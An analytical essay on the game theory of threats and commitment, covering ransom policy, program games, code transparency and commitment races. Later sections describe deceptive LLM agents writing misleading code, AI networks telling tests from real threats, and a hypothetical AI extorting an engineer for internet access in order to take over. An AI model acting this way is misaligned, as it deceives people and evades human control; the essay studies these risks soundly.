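*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies what happens when both sides, not just the target, might be obstinate. Two people have to divide a sum of money, and each may be an obstinate type who insists on a fixed share and never accepts less. An ordinary bargainer can begin by pretending to be obstinate, and then each waits for the other to give in.

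Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100 and obstinate types insist on $60. Whoever gives in gets $40. Each day of delay makes the money worth 1% less to them, so waiting one more day costs 40 cents, but it gains $20 if the other person gives in. Waiting is worth it only if the chance that the other will give in that day is at least 2%. In equilibrium the chance is exactly 2%, so each is indifferent between waiting and giving in.

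Someone who holds out looks more and more likely to be obstinate. In Abreu and Gul's solution, both bargainers become certain that the other is obstinate at the same moment, because nobody would keep waiting for a person who will never move. Suppose Alice initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob is obstinate, and Bob thinks there is a 1% chance that Alice is. If these probabilities grow by 2% a day, Bob would need about 115 days to convince Alice, and she would need 230 to convince him. For both to reach certainty together, Alice has to give in at the very start with a probability of 90%. Bob therefore usually gets his $60 at once because he is more likely to be obstinate, even though both are very likely ordinary bargainers.

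If each person starts with a 10% chance of being obstinate, neither gives in immediately. Half of these standoffs last longer than 17 days, and one in a hundred never ends because both people really are obstinate. A reputation for refusing therefore helps much less against a threatener who has a reputation for persisting. Abreu and Gul also show that the delay disappears as the chance of obstinacy on both sides approaches zero. The more patient bargainer then gets the larger share.

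### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

A government can benefit more than Bob from a record of refusing, since it can expect more kidnappings for as long as its citizens travel. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to ask when a government would want to commit in advance not to negotiate. One difficulty, described in *Terrorism and game theory* (2003), is that a government doesn't know how much it will lose by refusing until it knows who the hostage is.

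For example, suppose a government that has pledged never to pay would lose 10 units by conceding, 2 from the ransom and 8 from the kidnappings it would encourage. A typical hostage's death would be a loss of 6 units, so the government refuses. Then someone kidnaps a person whose death would be a loss of 15, and the government regrets its pledge. Kidnappers who foresee this have a reason to look for important hostages, or to keep taking people in the hope that one turns out to be important. Other kidnappers may not need a concession. A fanatical group can believe the pledge and still take hostages for the publicity or the chance of martyrdom.

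The American policy of making no concessions to terrorists began almost by accident. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, traces it to an answer President Nixon gave a reporter in March 1973. The Palestinian group Black September had seized two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had murdered Senator Robert Kennedy. When the reporter asked about this, Nixon replied that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news and killed both Americans and a Belgian official a few hours later.

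Jenkins gives three reasons why the policy may not deter kidnappers: they may not know about it, believe it or care about it. Kidnappers have had some reason to doubt it. In the 1980s, the United States secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help in freeing hostages in Lebanon. It has also let other governments make concessions for American hostages, and it hasn't stopped families and employers from paying. Kidnappers who want money don't care whether the government or the hostage's family pays. Many kidnappers who know the policy want something else, such as attention, protection from military attack, or the release of prisoners held by another country.

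### Does refusing reduce kidnapping?

In the 1970s, Jenkins and other researchers at the RAND Corporation studied hostage cases and found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and whether more kidnappings followed. The think tank New America reached a similar conclusion in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017). Its database lists at least 1,185 Westerners taken hostage abroad by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. Britain, which strictly refuses concessions, had 137 hostages, while France, which has a similar population and has often paid, had 143. The United States, which also refuses concessions, had 225, the most of any country.

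The comparison would be more informative if we knew how many British and French citizens the kidnappers could have reached. France may have had more people in dangerous places than Britain did, or fewer.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, looked at changes over time instead. They sorted countries into three groups by how often each granted concessions, and estimated that terrorists' negotiating successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%. Jenkins also thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it, though he admits the basis for this is uncertain.

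The two sets of findings can both be right. Jenkins reports little sign that kidnappers choose victims by nationality. In a war zone they take whoever they can get, or buy hostages from criminal gangs that do the same. If so, a French ransom makes kidnapping more profitable in general, and the next victim may be British, while the French get much of the benefit when a British refusal makes it less profitable. A threatener can't spare refusers, however good their record is, if she can't tell them from yielders until she has captured them.

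Hostages from countries that refuse to pay ransoms, such as Britain and the United States, have fared worse than others. According to New America, 81% of jihadist groups' hostages from European Union countries other than Britain went free, compared with 33% of British and 25% of American hostages. Of all American hostages in its database, 43% had died, were still captive or were unaccounted for, compared with 19% of Western hostages overall.

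As a rough calculation, suppose that a country that refuses concessions has 100 hostages, of whom 43 die or remain missing. If it made concessions, it might have 187 hostages, using the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues. At the general rate of 19%, about 36 of them would die or remain missing. On these numbers, refusing prevents 87 kidnappings but leaves about seven more people dead or missing. Like Bob with an unreliable sign, the country deters some threats, but not enough to make up for the harm from the rest.

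The calculation leaves out what terrorists do with the ransom money, which Jenkins considers a separate reason not to pay. It also assumes that American hostages would fare as well as others if their government paid, which may be false.

### The kidnappings that never happened

Deterred threats go unrecorded, which biases the data. Suppose 100 gangs who want money and 10 groups who want publicity would each kidnap one American if the United States paid ransoms. It refuses, and 60 of the gangs give up. A researcher then sees only 50 kidnappings. The publicity-seekers, who may be more willing to kill, now account for 20% of the cases instead of 9%. American hostages will seem to do worse than others even if the policy hasn't changed how any kidnapper treats them. Jenkins makes the related point that jihadist groups may kill Americans so often partly because they are intensely hostile to the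 United States.

The data can also be biased in the opposite direction, because families and companies that settle quickly and quietly may never appear in a database. This makes paying look rarer than it is. Governments also change their policies in response to kidnappings, so a year with many kidnappings can lead to a tough policy as well as result from one.

France's experience shows how hard it is to interpret such a change. In 2010, after kidnappers murdered the aid worker Michel Germaneau following a failed rescue, President Sarkozy resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. New America counts 16 French hostages who died between 2001 and 2016, 12 of them after that rescue attempt. But some of the hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for them, so refusing to pay wasn't the only cause. France also went on paying some kidnappers, including the Islamic State in 2014.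 French hostages therefore faced some of the dangers of a no-ransom policy even though kidnappers still had reason to expect money.

### Payments that nobody sees

Secret payments make public refusals less convincing. When guerrillas in Uruguay kidnapped the American official Dan Mitrione in 1970, the United States considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information, but the kidnappers killed him before any ransom was paid. The RAND researchers found that even after real rescues, terrorists elsewhere chose to believe that somebody had paid.

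Suppose yielders always pay but hide nine payments out of ten. After five threats, a yielder has a 59% chance of having no known payment on his record, while a refuser is certain to have none. A clean record over five threats therefore raises the odds that Bob is a refuser by a factor of only 1.7. He would need a clean record over twenty threats to reach the factor of more than 8 that Alice needs.

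The most convincing evidence of a refusal is the harm that follows it. If Bob says he refused and still has his $10,000, Alice may suspect that the other threatener backed down or that somebody else paid for him. If he is penniless, she has good reason to believe him. A hostage's death can likewise prove that a government refused, but this is a terrible way to establish a reputation, and it doesn't help the hostage.

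### Laws against paying

A government may also try to stop private targets from paying. Families and companies often face a kidnapper or a ransomware gang only once, so they have little reason to refuse for the sake of later victims, but a law against paying can give them one.

Governments have been cautious about prosecuting families who pay ransoms. American officials warned at least two families of hostages in Syria that they could face prosecution for paying. But Justice Department officials said they would not prosecute such families, and President Obama confirmed this in 2015. Britain acted indirectly. According to *Four Myths About Ransoms*, the home secretary banned British insurers from reimbursing ransoms paid to terrorists. Families who can't claim the money back will often be unable to raise it.

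Bans on ransomware payments have mostly covered public bodies. In 2021, North Carolina barred its state agencies and local governments from paying, and Florida did the same in 2022. In July 2025, the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Other businesses would only have to notify the government before they paid.

Such a ban has an advantage over a national policy on kidnapping. A gang can usually tell that it has broken into a city council's network, whereas a kidnapper in a war zone may not learn a captive's nationality until later. The gang can therefore spare the council and attack a private firm instead.

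But because publishing stolen files is so easy for a gang, the law has to stop almost every payment to have this effect. If even a few councils pay through a consultant and call it a recovery fee, the threats could continue. Jenkins thinks that what happens to kidnappers afterwards matters more than whether governments make concessions. Kidnappings decline where the police catch the kidnappers, the courts punish them severely and the authorities break up their gangs.

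## Agents that can read each other's code

A clean record shows Alice only what other people have found out about Bob's past. If Bob were a computer program, she could read his policy instead. A refuser's code would make any agent that ran it refuse, so a yielder who copied it would become a refuser.

Game theorists model agents that can read each other's code with program games. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program and then outputs an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell also apply it to human institutions, since one company can read another's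 bylaws.

### Two programs that cooperate

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating, so ordinary selfish players both defect and get 0.

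Suppose each player submits CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both players get 2. If either player switched to any other program, CliqueBot would defect against them and they would get at most 0, so this is a program equilibrium. But it is fragile, because two slightly different versions of CliqueBot will defect against each other (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*).

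Critch and colleagues describe a program called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which can cooperate with programs that aren't exact copies of it. It checks every possible proof up to a fixed length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. No program can exploit DUPOC as long as DUPOC's proof system proves only true statements.

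When two copies of DUPOC meet, each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that such a proof exists despite the apparent circularity. The theorem says that if a proof system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the claim itself. Take the claim that both copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of it exists, both copies will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the claim true. This conditional can be proved from the code, so by Löb's theorem the claim is provable too. Both programs will therefore find the proof and cooperate, provided they search far enough. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) used this method for idealised programs with unlimited time.

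### The threat game with readable programs

In the threat game, Alice's program decides whether to threaten Bob, and Bob's program decides whether to pay if she does. As before, a threat means she will press the button if he refuses. Suppose Alice can choose between two programs. One, which resembles DUPOC, threatens a target unless it can prove that the target will refuse. The other threatens every target regardless of its code. Bob can submit a program that always refuses or one that always pays.

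| Alice's program | Bob's program | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens unless it can prove he will refuse | Always refuses | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Threatens unless it can prove he will refuse | Always pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Threatens everybody | Always refuses | $9,500 | $0 |
| Threatens everybody | Always pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |

The first row is a program equilibrium. Alice would lose $500 by switching to the program that threatens everybody, and Bob would lose $1,000 by switching to the one that pays. But the last row is also an equilibrium. If Bob switched to refusing, Alice's program would threaten him anyway and he would lose everything. Alice can't gain by switching, because she already has the most she can get in this game.

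Both outcomes would be equilibria even if neither side could read anything. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such equilibria always remain equilibria when programs become readable, as long as the players don't randomise. This is because a program that ignores its input works like an ordinary action. If the other player's program ignores yours, you can't gain from its ability to read yours.

Tennenholtz proved a more general result, called a folk theorem. As Cooper and colleagues state it, players can achieve average payoffs in a program equilibrium exactly when those payoffs are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of actions, possibly random ones, produces them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least his minimax payoff, which is the best he can do against the strategy that is worst for him.

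The worst Bob can do to Alice is refuse, and her best reply is to leave him alone, so her minimax payoff is $10,000. The worst Alice can do to Bob is threaten, and his best reply is to pay, so his minimax payoff is $9,000. Any feasible outcome that gives them at least these amounts is therefore possible in equilibrium. For example, Alice's program could threaten Bob half the time and Bob's could always pay, which gives them $10,500 and $9,500 on average. To make this an equilibrium, each program checks that the other's code is exactly the code specified for this outcome. If it isn't, Alice's program always threatens and Bob's always refuses.

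Some of these equilibria are wasteful. Suppose Alice's program threatens in one encounter out of ten and Bob's refuses half of her threats. Alice then presses the button in one encounter out of twenty, even though each program has read the other's code perfectly. On average, Alice ends with $10,025 and Bob with $9,450, both still above their minimax payoffs.

Bob's position gets worse if Alice can choose how much to demand. She could then demand his whole $10,000, so his minimax payoff would be zero, and in some equilibria he would pay her almost everything he has.

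So perfect readability lets Alice see whether Bob is a refuser or a yielder in every row of the table, but it doesn't settle who prevails. Bob gains from being a refuser only if Alice's program responds to what it reads. If she expects him to adapt to her program, she would rather submit one that doesn't respond to his. Who gets their way may depend on who submits a program first.

### Running the other program

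Alice could also run Bob's program to find out what it will do. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn what it will do.

In their main example, a woman with $100,000 considers letting a company's AI assistant manage her savings. If the assistant is honest, she and the company make $25,000 each. But the company may have told it to steal everything, so she normally keeps her money in the bank. Now suppose she can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in a sandbox first. In one equilibrium, she does this five times out of six and otherwise trusts the assistant blindly, while the company cheats 7% of the time. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. (A follow-up, Kovařík and Conitzer (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation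 in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, found that simulation may no longer help both sides if it reveals only the probabilities of the other side's actions.)

Simulation can also create new dangers. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two people considering a business together, in which one would protect their profits with a four-letter password. The other would normally never try to guess it, because a wrong guess means jail. But if he can simulate his partner choosing the password, he can learn it and steal the money. His partner foresees this and refuses to go into business with him, so both are worse off.

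Similarly, simulating targets can enable new threats. When 80% of targets are refusers and Alice can't tell which, she threatens nobody, so the refusers protect the 20% who would pay. If she can simulate targets for less than $200 each, she profits by simulating them all and threatening only those who would pay.

However, a target who can choose his policy may benefit from being simulated. If Bob knows that Alice will simulate him and then do whatever is best for her, he should become a refuser, and she will leave him alone. He is in effect moving first. Kovařík and colleagues note that in threat games, simulation removes the equilibrium that the simulating side prefers, in which Alice threatens and Bob pays, but only if somebody subsidises simulation so that she always uses it. Without a subsidy, that equilibrium survives even if simulation is free, because Alice is already sure that Bob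 will pay and has no reason to check.

Their model also assumes that a player who has simulated the other never carries out a threat at a loss to herself. This rules out the program that threatens everybody. If Alice can submit that program, Bob can't rely on her to act on what she would learn by simulating him.

### Programs that can read only part

Alice may learn something about Bob's program without seeing all of it. Duclaux and colleagues describe this with a transparency map, which specifies, for each program Bob might submit, the probability Alice's program will assign to every program it could be. If Bob's program is fully transparent, her program assigns probability 1 to the right one. If it is opaque, her program assigns the same probabilities whatever he submits. If it is partly transparent and Bob submits a refuser, her program might assign 70% to its being a refuser and 30% to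 its being a yielder.

Duclaux and colleagues tested how transparency affects play in the prisoner's dilemma, using eight simple programs, including DUPOC. They measured transparency from 0 to 1, as how much of the uncertainty about the other program's identity the map removes. They also gave the programs a level of caution, so that a program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if it is at least 80% confident that the other program is one it would cooperate with. They simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common.

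Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8, both players defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 when programs with similar behaviour were hard to tell apart, and 0.07 when programs with similar code were hard to tell apart. With a caution of 1, cooperation required full transparency. These single thresholds depend on an assumption about how long certain proofs must be, which is an open problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

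Alice's rule has the same form, with a threshold of two-thirds. But both players in the prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, whereas Alice prefers the equilibrium in which Bob pays, so the result for that game doesn't show that transparency would protect Bob.

### Language models that write and read programs

For a long time, people studied program games only on paper or with a few programs written by hand. Language models can now write the programs and read them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well models read code. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and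 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string.

Even this might not be enough to stop Alice from threatening Bob. Suppose her reader is right about 88% of refusers and 88% of yielders. When it classes Bob as a refuser, the odds that he is one rise by a factor of about 7.3. If 20% of agents are refusers, the odds must rise by a factor of more than 8 to deter her, so she would threaten him anyway. Newer models probably read code better than those of 2025, and Bob can help by writing code that is easy to read.

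In the second experiment, agents based on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. They played ten matches in a row and could study the opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit their opponents and were the only ones that often wrote code designed to mislead a reader. A yielder could also try to mislead Alice with its code, but the deceptive agents in the experiment did not do much better than their opponents.

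The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents kept adapting to each other, but they relied increasingly on how the opponent had played, even though they could read its code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate which kinds of agent would spread in a large population. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the pure payoff-maximisers took over. Here too, readable code was not enough to ensure cooperation. Neither game involved threats, so we can't tell from these experiments how often such agents would settle on refusing or paying.

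### Is this the code that runs?

All these models assume that the code Alice reads is the code the other agent will run. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other agent might supply fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. An agent that would give in can show her the code of one that would refuse as easily as it can say "I never pay", so the code she is shown is not, by itself, credible evidence that the agent will refuse.

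Special hardware can help an agent prove which code it is running. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer chip that protects the code inside it, even from the machine's owner. Through remote attestation, the chip can also send an outsider cryptographic proof of which code is running there. For a neural network, the proof can include a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the network. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists products of this kind from Intel, AMD and ARM, and reports that the protection slows language models on Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%. However, researchers have extracted secrets from these environments by measuring how long operations take or which parts of memory they use.

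Attestation shows Alice which program Bob is running when she checks, but Bob has a reason to switch programs after she threatens him. He needs an arrangement that he can't undo, for example one in which the sealed program holds the only key to his money. A smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) could also work if its author left no way to change it. Even then, Bob might pay from another account or a friend might pay for him, so Alice has to verify his finances as well as his code.

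She also has to work out what the code will do. No method can determine this for every program, but proofs are feasible for simple ones. Duclaux and colleagues used the proof-checking language Lean to verify how their programs play against each other, except for a few pairings that depend on the open problem about proof lengths. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. A program that always refuses would be one of the easiest to check.

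A trained neural network is much harder to read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the network's policy is spread over millions of numbers, called weights, with no readable structure. Different sets of weights can also produce the same behaviour. Alice therefore can't tell whether Bob will pay just by having a copy of his weights. The paper suggests having language models write policies as source code, which other models can read.

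Mathematical models can skip this difficulty by assuming that each player's behaviour responds to the other's parameters. In *Parametric Open Source Games* by Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), a formula turns both players' parameters into each player's probability of cooperating, and each player adjusts its own parameter to earn more. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, players who start near even odds of cooperating begin to move towards cooperation if the other's parameter affects their behaviour more than a third as strongly as their own does. When Todorov and colleagues made the players learn from scratch how to respond to each other's parameters, the players did not reliably learn to do so.

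In 2026, Alice can test Bob's network by sending a copy of it thousands of threats and measuring how often it gives in. She can then use attestation to confirm that the network she is about to threaten has the same hash. The test is informative only if the network can't tell the fake threats from real ones, because otherwise it could refuse every fake threat and still give in to a real one. Kovařík and colleagues expect that as AI agents grow more capable, it will become harder to keep them from recognising tests.

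Bob could make verification easier by leaving most decisions to the network but giving control of his money to a short program that never pays threateners. Alice would then need to verify only the short program. But this program has to recognise threats, and the line between threats, warnings and trades is often unclear. A program that blocked every payment with a penalty for refusing would also stop Bob from paying his rent. If the program instead relied on the network to identify threats, Alice would have to test the network again.

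## Threateners who commit first or ignore signals

Even if Alice can read Bob's program and check that it will run, the program protects him only if she reads it before she decides whether to threaten him. If she has already committed to threatening him, or has resolved to do so whatever she finds, no evidence about his policy will stop her, however reliable.

### The mayor and the crime boss

In a hypothetical town, nobody can break a hypnotic suggestion. A newly elected mayor has many secrets, and several people plan to blackmail him. Paying would leave him 10 units worse off, and exposure 100. A blackmailer gains 20 units if he pays and loses 1 if he refuses and she exposes him.

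On his first day in office, the mayor broadcasts a live video in which a hypnotist plants the suggestion that he will never give in to blackmail. A blackmailer would now lose 1 by threatening him and nothing by leaving him alone, so she leaves him alone.

This works so well that every new mayor copies it. The local crime boss knows this, and on the evening of the next election she sends the winner a video of her own. In it, a hypnotist plants the suggestion that she will blackmail the new mayor even if he has made himself unable to give in. The mayor can now only choose between losing 10 and losing 100. If he goes ahead with his own session in the morning, he will lose 100, so he does better to cancel it and pay the 10.

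The mayor's broadcast would have been just as convincing the second time, but unlike the first blackmailers, the crime boss had no decision left for it to influence. As we saw with Bob, refusing is better than giving in only if refusers face far fewer threats than yielders. The boss threatens both equally often, so refusing can't be the better choice against her.

She took a risk, because the mayor might have visited the hypnotist that afternoon. But she stood to gain 20 and lose 1, so the video was worth making if there was more than a 1 in 21 chance that he would see it in time and give in. For Alice, who gains $1,000 or loses $500, the chance would have to be above 1 in 3.

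A future mayor can respond by visiting the hypnotist before he runs for office, and the boss by binding herself to blackmail anyone who ever becomes mayor. Each therefore has a reason to act first. If they visit their hypnotists on the same evening, before either has seen the other's video, she will expose him and both will lose. Schelling's hagglers had the same problem when their final offers crossed in the post.

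### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes contests of this kind among "consequentialists", agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. A Bob who follows CDT is one of them. Consequentialists are bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the other does. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window will win, as long as the other driver can still steer.

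Which agent commits "first" depends on whether an agent has learned of the other's commitment by the time it makes its own, not on which one acts earlier. Suppose that in January Alice correctly predicts that Bob will bind himself in March, so she gives up her plan to threaten him. Bob has then committed first, although he acted later.

Predicting a rival can therefore have the same effect as opening the crime boss's video. This gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought very much. Kokotajlo argues that consequentialists as a group would benefit from learning more about the world and each other before they commit, but each of them gains by committing earlier, when it knows less. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which could have gone badly if she had been able to make the threat binding.

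Kokotajlo gives several reasons why threats and costly fights, which are fairly rare among people, might not be rare among AI systems. An AI system might bind itself simply by changing its code, and might find it easier than a person would to prove that it had done so. Some systems might be hard to retaliate against, or have little reason to care about their reputations. *Precommitments* (2026), an essay on the uses of binding oneself, argues that people can never commit absolutely, because they can always break a promise later, however public it was. The essay calls commitment races perhaps the most dangerous possibility that commitments create.

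### When two refusers meet

A race to commit first can end badly even if neither side wants to bully anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to resisting bullies and punishing them heavily. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds what the Nash bargaining solution would allow, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard definitions of a reasonable bargain. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

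For example, suppose the two systems have $100 to divide and get nothing if they can't agree. The first could use all of it, but the second can't use more than $60. The Nash solution gives each $50, because equal shares have the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first $62.50 and the second $37.50, which is 62.5% of the most each could have had. If each insists on the standard that favours it, their demands add up to $112.50, and each regards the other as a bully. In Kokotajlo's story, they meet many years after making their commitments and end up in all-out war.

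Neither system thinks of itself as a threatener. Even if each gave the other perfect evidence that it never backs down, they would still fight, because both committed before they could see that evidence.

### Refusing to look

The mayor could also leave the crime boss's video unopened. If the boss knows that he never opens anything from her, she has no reason to visit the hypnotist. A driver in a game of chicken can also put on a blindfold so that he can't see whether the other driver has thrown away her steering wheel. She then can't frighten him by throwing it away.

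However, the mayor's refusal to look deters the crime boss only if she learns of it before she binds herself, so a commitment to ignore commitments, like any other, has to be made and seen first. She may also find a way to get her message to him anyway. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists the ability to make another agent receive an unwanted message among the things that affect whether extortion works. If the boss does bind herself, a mayor who hasn't looked will go ahead with his own session and lose 100.

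A threatener can also gain by ignoring her targets' policies. Suppose 70% of targets adapt to whatever they learn about Alice's policy, and the other 30% refuse whatever she does. If she threatens only targets who would pay, the 70% will all become refusers and she will earn nothing. If she threatens everybody, the 70% will pay, and she will earn an average of 0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $500 = $550. She does best to ignore even perfect evidence of a target's policy, because targets who know she will heed it have a reason to become refusers. The program that threatens everybody could therefore be part of a program equilibrium.

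### Does updateless decision theory help?

An agent that follows UDT doesn't need to bind itself early, because it keeps to the policy that looked best beforehand. It also doesn't need to fear learning things, since its policy already settles which facts will affect its actions. So it might seem able to stay out of commitment races altogether.

A policy can only be best according to some set of beliefs, and the agent has to settle on those beliefs at some point. In the example above, Alice ignores signals because she believes that 70% of targets will adapt to her. If the true figure is 20%, she loses $200 on average by threatening everybody, and four out of five targets lose all their money. She could have discovered her mistake by studying the targets. But if they know that she will stop threatening people once she finds enough refusers, they have a reason to become refusers. Letting her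 choice depend on a fact can save her from an error, but it also gives anyone who can change that fact some power over her.

She can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to use. Targets can influence that later decision if it depends on what she has learned, and if it doesn't, she has fixed her policy in advance. UDT therefore doesn't end the race to commit first. If two updateless agents each start out confident that the other will yield, both will stand firm.

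An agent may be able to tell which kinds of knowledge are safe to acquire. Learning physics probably won't weaken its position, but working out exactly what a particular rival will demand might. The agent could put off thinking about its rivals until it understands bargaining better. This seems sensible, though the agent has to judge what is safe to learn while it still knows little, and different agents may judge differently.

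### When the worse predictor gains

*Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that an agent can benefit from being the worse predictor. Suppose Alice can read Bob perfectly and he can't read her at all. Bob is then the first mover, as he was when she simulated him. Even if she binds herself to threaten everybody, this can't influence his policy, because he doesn't know about it when he chooses. If he could read her and she couldn't read him, she would be the first mover. She could bind herself to threaten everybody, and he would see this and adopt a policy of giving in.

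The advantage comes from being predictable, since predicting badly doesn't help an agent that others can't predict either. The advantage also disappears if the better predictor commits before predicting what the other agent will do.

The worse predictor must also be able to bind himself to a policy. Baumann suggests that advanced AI systems might predict people perfectly while remaining opaque to them. In one scenario, such a system demands that an engineer connect it to the internet. It threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later manages to take over the world some other way. If the engineer had firmly bound himself to refuse, the system would see this and have no reason to threaten him. But it would also see if he had no firm policy, and Baumann suspects that most people would give in if they hadn't prepared.

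Bob also needs stronger evidence to influence Alice than she needs to influence him. Alice will leave Bob alone only if she is more than two-thirds sure that he will refuse, but Bob does better to yield if he thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that she will ignore his policy. A plausible rumour that Alice ignores signals could therefore be enough to make him yield.

### Refusing committed threateners too

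Perhaps the mayor should refuse the crime boss even after seeing her video. She visited the hypnotist only because she expected the mayor to give in once he knew about the visit.

A commenter under *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that refusing a "rock with an ultimatum", an agent that has made a demand and can no longer withdraw it, has no effect on the rock but punishes the earlier decision to become one. Some agents might try to hide that they once had a choice. But if most rocks turn out to have had one, targets will become suspicious of all rocks and refuse them too.

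Whether this policy is worthwhile depends on how many threateners ever made that decision. Suppose Bob meets 100 threateners, with a new $10,000 each time. Six would threaten him whatever policy anyone had, and might be fanatics or programs whose authors never considered how targets would respond. The other 94 will bind themselves if it is profitable. If Bob gives in to threateners who have bound themselves, all 94 will do so, and he will lose $1,000 every time. If he refuses everybody, the 94 will leave him alone and the six will each destroy his $10,000, so he will lose $600 on average. But if 20 of the 100 would threaten him regardless of policy, refusing would cost him $2,000 on average, and he would do better to pay. The dividing line is again D/H, here one in ten.

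Bob would do best if he could recognise the six and pay only them, which would cost him $60 on average. Paying them wouldn't encourage anyone to threaten him, because the six would do so whatever his policy was. But the other 94 would then have a reason to pretend to be fanatics.

The demand itself may give Bob a clue about whether the threatener considered how her targets would react. If she didn't, she is unlikely to have demanded exactly what they would be willing to concede. The 2025 essay opens with a story about an AI system that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. It threatens people with torture unless they make paperclips, then demands that they also let humanity die out, because it has predicted that the harsher demand will make them more compliant. A demand fitted this closely to its victims suggests that their expected reactions shaped the threat, so a known policy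 of refusing might have prevented it.

A threatener can use the same argument in reverse. If Alice spares targets who have turned themselves into refusers, she rewards them for doing so, whereas they gain nothing from the change if she threatens them anyway. Logic alone doesn't determine whether Alice or Bob should back down, and the payoffs in this game favour Alice, since a stand-off costs her $500 and Bob $10,000.

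Other considerations favour Bob. A successful threat only moves money between agents and a failed one destroys it, so an agent that doesn't yet know whether it will be a threatener or a target has no reason to want threats to exist. Baumann suggests that an updateless agent might refrain from extortion for this reason, even after learning that it could profit, if it believes that other agents' decisions are strongly correlated with its own. A threatener who ignores signals will also waste a lot of money if most of the agents she meets have evolved or learned to resist bullies. But these considerations can only influence someone who is still deciding what kind of threatener to be, so they won't affect the six fanatics.

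### A delay before commitments bind

Agents could also agree on rules that make collisions less likely. Suppose drivers in a game of chicken have to register their commitments on a shared public record, and a commitment becomes binding only after a minute. Before then, each driver files a sealed decision to keep or cancel their commitment. Only the driver who registered second may make this decision depend on the other driver's.

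Alice registers a commitment not to swerve one second into the game. Bob, who hasn't seen it, registers the same commitment a second later. Normally they would crash, but under these rules Bob can file a decision to cancel his commitment if Alice keeps hers. She keeps hers, so he swerves.

The decisions are sealed because the drivers would otherwise start a new race to show that they had made up their minds. To discourage leaks, the rules let anyone who learns of a sealed decision early cancel the associated commitment. If Alice shows Bob that she has decided to drive straight, he can cancel her commitment. She might get around this by announcing her decision and paying a reliable go-between to seal and file it.

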